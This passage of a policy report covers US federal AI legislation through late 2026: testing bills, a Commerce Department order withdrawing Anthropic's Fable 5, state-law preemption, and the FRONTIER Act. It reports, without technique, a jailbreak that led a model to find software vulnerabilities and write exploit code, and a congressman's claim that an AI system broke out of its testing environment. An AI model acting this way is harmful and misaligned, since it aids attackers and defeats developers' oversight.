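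This falls short of licensing, because the bill does not require models to pass the tests. A developer that cooperated fully could release a model that had done badly in every one. The ban on deployment also applies only when a system leaves the developer's custody, so it would not stop a company from using a dangerous model internally. The bill mentions licensing only as a topic for the Energy Secretary to cover in recommendations to Congress, due within 360 days. The Secretary would also have to develop options for controlling superintelligent AI, including "potential nationalization", which Thierer had joked on the podcast was the only place left to go after the 2023 hearing.

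The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. Hawley called the bill "pretty modest" in Raw Story's *Clueless Capitol Hill jolted as latest tech development deemed too dangerous* (2026). The Senate referred the bill to the Commerce Committee the day it was introduced and had taken no further action by June 2026, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*.

### The order against Fable 5

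That same month, the Trump administration blocked a frontier model without any new law. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to selected cybersecurity partners. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone.

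Three days later, Alan Rozenshtein examined the legal basis in the Lawfare article *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026). He explained that export law lets the department impose a licence requirement immediately by letter, without the usual public consultation. Sending a model's weights abroad fits the definition of an export well, but Fable 5's users sent questions to Anthropic's servers and never received the weights. Export controls have not traditionally covered this kind of foreign access to American software. The House had passed a bill in January to extend the controls to remote access, which suggests that its members doubted the existing law was enough. The provisions the department cited were also an odd fit. A contributor to the Harvard Law Review's blog noted that one concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a set list of countries, whereas the order covered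 foreign nationals from every country.

The two sides also disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Anthropic replied that the flaws were minor and that weaker models could find them too. It later reported that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit. This evidence is relevant, but Anthropic produced it and has the most to gain from it.

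In *Congress Should Do Something*, a Lawfare assessment of the Great American AI Act, the AI law researcher Charlie Bullock called the order against Anthropic "a de facto licensing regime" (Bullock 2026). He left open whether the order was wise, but objected that the government had improvised with powers designed for other purposes and had given Anthropic no due process. Opponents of licensing also objected. An executive order signed on 2 June had ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, and *The Fable Fiasco*, published by Thierer's think tank, R Street, described the action against Anthropic as exactly the kind of compulsory clearance that the president had disclaimed.

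The controls lasted 18 days. Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also interrupts more harmless coding work. It also promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models, along with staff and computing power for joint research. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and customers regained access the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his office had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model. Axios reported that OpenAI had meanwhile limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers at the government's request.

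Executive discretion provided the speed Smith wanted, since the department acted three days after the release. But the department had published no standard for how serious a jailbreak must be to warrant action, and Rozenshtein noted reports that it had no plans to restrict rival models with similar abilities. Anthropic was also fighting a Pentagon blacklisting in court, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. Outsiders could not tell whether the government was responding to a dangerous model or punishing a company it disliked. A statute would not rule out favouritism, but it would give a court a standard for judging the decision.

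Neither of the senators' proposals would clearly have covered this case. Under the 2025 bill, Anthropic would have submitted Fable 5 for testing and could then have released it. The Energy Department would have had no express power to withdraw it over a jailbreak found later. The 2023 framework attached conditions to a licence but did not specify when the oversight body could suspend one. Graham's idea of a licence that an agency can take away comes closest. To make it work, Congress would have to decide what evidence justifies a suspension, how soon the company can challenge it, and whether a competitor's model with the same flaw must be withdrawn too.

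## Why comprehensive bills stalled, and the dispute over state AI laws

By 5 December 2026, three and a half years after Schumer presented his framework, Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law. Lawfare's contributors and others have offered several explanations, most of which apply to only part of that period.

### Explanations for the stall

Frazier pointed to the committee system in May 2024, and the problem he described persists. In July 2026, six House members introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill on the most advanced models, and the House sent it to two committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, Space, and Technology, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). But committees do not explain all of the delay. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Party leaders largely control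 what the House votes on, so this delay was probably their choice. The House did pass a narrower bill that week, which would have state regulators consider charging data centres the full cost of the new power they need.

Another explanation is that the Insight Forums produced no bill text. Frazier complained about this in July 2024 on a Lawfare podcast, *David Rubenstein, Dean Ball, and Alan Rozenshtein on AI Federalism* (Ball, Frazier and colleagues, 2024), where he likened the Senate roadmap to a "Harvard Kennedy School policy memo". His criticism was fair at the time, but members had introduced dozens of AI bills by September 2026, as Bullis (2026) noted in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, so a lack of text was no longer the problem.

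Ball and Rozenshtein (2024) suggested in *Congress Should Preempt State AI Safety Legislation* that Congress's inaction on model safety might be "a deliberate choice" rather than the result of gridlock. They noted that the roadmap stressed enforcing existing laws and that neither presidential candidate was calling for safety rules on models. Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, added on the podcast that people worried about catastrophe had been given many chances to make their case and had failed to persuade Washington. Frazier doubted that the argument had been decided on its merits, because industry lobbyists had spent heavily on it. Congress's inaction is consistent with both explanations, so it isn't evidence for one over the other.

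Schumer blamed Senate Republicans when talks on AI legislation broke down in December 2024. A search found no Republican account of the talks to compare with his. Democrats controlled the Senate that month and Republicans controlled the House, so either party could have stopped a bill.

The change of administration in January 2025 helps explain why comprehensive bills stalled in the two years after it, though not in the two years before. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote that the administration had treated even basic transparency rules as a gift to China (Trahan, 2026, *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*). In September 2026, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described consensus as elusive because Trump opposed regulation. That month, some House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until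 Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*.

On the 2024 podcast, David Rubenstein, a professor of constitutional law at Washburn University, predicted that AI laws would become harder to pass as people learned the details and more of them joined the debate. He pointed to data privacy, where industry fought a national law for years. The states went first, and by his count as many as 14 had passed a privacy law. A bipartisan federal bill later gained support but failed partly over preemption, because states with strong laws would not accept a weaker national one. An earlier federal law would have had no state laws to override. With more than 600 AI bills pending in the states, Rubenstein thought the AI industry had good reason to press Congress for a law soon.

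He was right about preemption, but wider attention has also helped legislation. Jay Obernolte, who had chaired the House task force, spent months looking for a Democrat to join him on a preemption bill. According to Bullock, Trahan joined him only after Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026, and the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks persuaded her. By September, *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) found lawmakers generally more willing to regulate, but unlikely to do so quickly.

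### Whether states should regulate models

Ball and Rozenshtein thought only the federal government should regulate the development of AI models, and they wanted Congress to override state laws that do so. States could keep most of their power to regulate particular uses of AI, such as hiring, and to apply technology-neutral laws on conduct, such as fraud.

Ball and Rozenshtein were responding to SB 1047, the California bill that the governor later vetoed. It would have required developers of the largest models to give "reasonable assurance", under oath, that a model could not cause a mass-casualty attack or $500 million in damage to critical infrastructure. Ball and Rozenshtein doubted that a state with a $60 billion deficit could hire the experts to oversee this, and noted that state legislators cannot see classified intelligence. They also feared a patchwork of rules for products that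 companies distribute nationally. Their main objection was that, because most of the large AI companies are in California, its legislature could decide how much risk the whole country should accept, although most Americans cannot vote there.

They proposed three ways for Congress to preempt such laws:

- It could forbid states to restrict the distribution of open-weight models.
- It could reserve technical standards to federal agencies such as NIST, while letting states set conditions for the software they buy themselves.
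- It could limit liability by presuming that the user is responsible for misuse, unless evidence shows otherwise.

On the podcast, Rozenshtein compared SB 1047 with California's limits on car emissions. Those limits also affect the whole country, he said, but they reduce smog in Los Angeles, whereas a novel bioweapon would threaten everyone. Rubenstein replied that California has an interest in preventing a catastrophe that might happen there. He also thought the bill had started a debate Congress would not otherwise have had.

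They disagreed mainly about what should happen while Congress does nothing. Rozenshtein was content to wait, and would accept a national consensus to pass no safety law. Rubenstein would let states fill the gap, partly because single-party control of most state governments makes it easier for them to act. He could imagine Congress replacing state rules with federal ones, but not preempting them without a replacement.

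That December, the House task force set out options ranging from a federal minimum to a federal maximum and said Congress could treat different subjects differently, but it recommended only a study. Adam Thierer was less patient, and in May 2025 he and Frazier warned in Lawfare that a "growing patchwork of parochial regulatory policies" could weaken American innovation as competition with China intensified. An early version of a reply, *When it Comes to AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States off*, on the New York State Senate's website, accused them of exaggerating the costs of regulation and minimising the costs of having none.

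State laws on frontier models have so far been fairly similar. Bullock found the transparency rules in the New York and Illinois laws substantially identical to California's. Trahan argued that California's law had not harmed America's lead, since many of the top AI companies were still in the state. But the law had applied for less than a year and imposed few duties, so its record is weak evidence of what stricter or conflicting state laws would do.

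### The moratorium

The Maryland state senator Katie Fry Hester and Gary Marcus replied to Thierer and Frazier in Lawfare on 19 May 2025, in *On AI Policy, Congress Shouldn’t Cut States Off at the Knees* (Hester and Marcus, 2025). By then, House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium into a budget bill. Hester and Marcus quoted the moratorium's text, which barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems.

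Hester and Marcus mainly objected that the moratorium would block state AI laws without replacing them. Twenty states had restricted deepfakes in election campaigns, and Colorado had passed a law on AI in important decisions about consumers and employees. The moratorium would have made these laws unenforceable for a decade, even if AI systems caused measurable harm. Hester and Marcus went too far in writing that states could not regulate AI "in any way". According to Bullock, the moratorium spared generally applicable laws, so a state could still have prosecuted someone who used a chatbot to commit fraud. Their constitutional argument was also weak, because the Tenth Amendment reserves to the states only the powers that the Constitution does not give to Congress, and Congress can regulate interstate commerce. Hester and Marcus expected their opponents to raise this point but did not answer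 it.

The House passed the moratorium as part of a budget bill, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strike it, much as Rubenstein had predicted a year earlier. The bill was exempt from the Senate's 60-vote rule, so that rule does not explain the moratorium's defeat.

Despite the lopsided vote, Republicans were circulating new language to block state enforcement by November, Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*. Trahan wrote that the White House tried to add the ban to a defence bill and, when that failed, ordered the Justice Department to target states with their own AI protections. The privacy group EPIC has contested every federal preemption effort since December 2025. In Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), it argued that neither a president nor an agency can erase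 state laws. That is broadly correct, since an executive order by itself does not override a valid state law, but an agency's rules can if Congress has given the agency that power.

### What the Great American AI Act offered in exchange

In their discussion draft of June 2026, Obernolte and Trahan proposed federal rules in exchange for preemption, an approach that Rubenstein had thought possible. Obernolte, who had supported the moratorium, accepted serious duties for AI companies, while Trahan accepted limits on the states. The draft has 45 sections on subjects from school AI lessons to labour statistics. Bullock's article in Lawfare concentrates on those about catastrophic risk.

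Frontier developers would have to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They would also publish a model card for each release, with the model's capabilities, limitations and test results. Developers would have to tell the government if someone stole a model's weights or if a model's behavior suggested a catastrophic danger. Independent auditors would regularly check whether each developer was following its framework and whether its precautions were adequate.

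CAISI would run the system. It would leave NIST, which does not regulate, and receive $100 million a year and the power to write binding rules. It would license auditors and could revoke their licences. It would also set minimum requirements for audits and write rules on conflicts of interest.

Bullock thought this power was the draft's main advantage over state law. In Illinois, AI companies will choose and pay their own auditors, and state law requires little more of an auditor than "demonstrated competence". Auditors would then have a reason to compete for clients by being lenient. California's transparency law has a similar weakness. Elon Musk's xAI complied by publishing what Bullock called a "barebones framework", and the state has no realistic way to demand a better one. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could set a minimum quality for such documents. Bullock also argued that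 the federal government needs years to build expertise and should start before an emergency.

He also found gaps in the draft. It would protect employees who report a violation of federal law, but not those who warn the government about a serious danger that is legal. A company could hire an auditor, hand over its records and then ignore the findings, because the draft does not clearly require it to fix anything. CAISI would depend on the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, had shown little concern about AI safety. Bullock nevertheless called the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI that anyone had proposed, but he thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because of its effect on state laws.

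### A chatbot law and a ban on selling pork

The draft bill would bar states for three years from enforcing any law "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". It defines development as what a developer does before deploying a model, including training it, fine-tuning it (further training to adjust its behaviour) and deciding whether it is safe to release. It exempts generally applicable laws and state laws on activities "occurring upon or after the deployment" of a model, as quoted in The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*.

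Some commentators read this narrowly, expecting it to override only the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models and any similar laws passed later. Bullock would have welcomed that result, because a federal version would replace each rule the states lost. A supporter quoted in *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, also said that states would still be able to protect children.

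Bullock doubted that courts would agree. Idaho's law on conversational AI safety, for example, applies to companies that operate chatbots, and an operator may use a model built by another company. Such a law might forbid sexual conversations with children. If the operator can comply by checking users' ages or filtering the chatbot's replies, the law regulates what happens after deployment and should survive. But if the only reliable way to comply is to retrain the model, a court might hold that the law regulates development, even though it never mentions developers.

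Bullock cites *National Meat Association v. Harris* as precedent, a Supreme Court case about a federal law that prevents states from adding their own rules for slaughterhouses. California had banned the sale of meat from certain pigs. Bullock describes them as inhumanely raised, but the case concerned pigs that could not walk. The state argued that it was regulating sales. The Court held that the ban "functions as a command to slaughterhouses". Otherwise, it reasoned, a state could impose any rule on slaughterhouses by banning the sale of meat produced in ways it disapproved of.

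The comparison has limits. Bullock acknowledges that the federal meat law has a broader preemption clause, and no existing preemption statute uses the words "specifically regulating". He places them between "relating to", which would cover almost any law connected with AI, and "expressly regulates", which would cover only laws that name the forbidden subject. A chatbot operator may also have more ways to comply than a slaughterhouse did. If so, whether a given state law survives might depend on how well filters work at the time a judge hears the case. A state could also argue that retraining a model already in use is not development, since the definition covers only what happens before deployment. The developer would answer that the retrained model is a new one.

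Bullock therefore put chatbot laws among those the draft might override. He was more confident that it would override a Texas law against developing AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material. He worried most about laws that states had yet to write, because the dangers of AI will probably grow between 2027 and 2029 and states have found it easier than Congress to pass AI laws. He feared that the 2026 rules could remain in place indefinitely. A three-year limit makes that seem less likely, but Congress could extend the limit, and AI can change a lot in three years.

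### The FRONTIER Act and the next Congress

On 23 July 2026, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the catastrophic-risk part of their draft as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, with two more sponsors from each party. It would require model cards, risk frameworks, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026), Republican Erin Houchin said that an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week. Democrat Suhas Subramanyam called the bill imperfect but wanted something that could pass.

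The sponsors narrowed the preemption, seeking a single national standard for transparency, auditing and the reporting of catastrophic risks. According to PRIA, a service that summarises bills, the bill would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers in those three areas but leave general state laws in force. This is close to the trade Bullock had asked for, and the ban would not obviously cover Idaho's chatbot law or the Texas law. PRIA also lists penalties of up to $10 million, and up to ten years in prison, for violating emergency orders under the bill.

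Despite its narrower preemption, the bill had seen no action since its referral to committees, according to LegiScan's record from early September. An August opinion article in Fortune (2026) warned that the fight over state laws could derail legislation the country needed. Rival bills include Hawley and Blumenthal's plan for mandatory testing and Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Bullock considered the best model for protecting employees.

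There is no statute, but leading AI companies signed a set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord, on 29 September. Obernolte and Trahan issued a joint statement on it two days later, according to *Press Releases* from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte.

Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. They take control in January, when the FRONTIER Act will lapse unless Congress passes it first. Trahan wrote on 1 December that she was updating it. Her new version would place independent evaluators inside the largest AI companies and require reports of near misses. If a developer did not do enough about a catastrophic risk, the government could order specific corrections or pause its models. CAISI has become CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how the center's mission, staff and independence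 have changed (*The 2026 Midterms and AI*, 2026).

The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) predicted in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that a stronger bill with narrower preemption would pass in the first few months of 2027. He expected it to require testing and approval of the most powerful models, which would amount to licensing. With 56 Senate seats, Democrats would need only four Republicans to end debate. Hashim thought Trump might sign such a bill because AI companies were softening their opposition and the defeat could discredit his advisers.

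Londono (2026) drew nearly the opposite conclusion in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, arguing that the threat of a veto gives Congress a reason to pass lighter rules that the president could accept. Even with the 261 House seats in Hashim's highest early count, Democrats would need 29 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto if every member voted.
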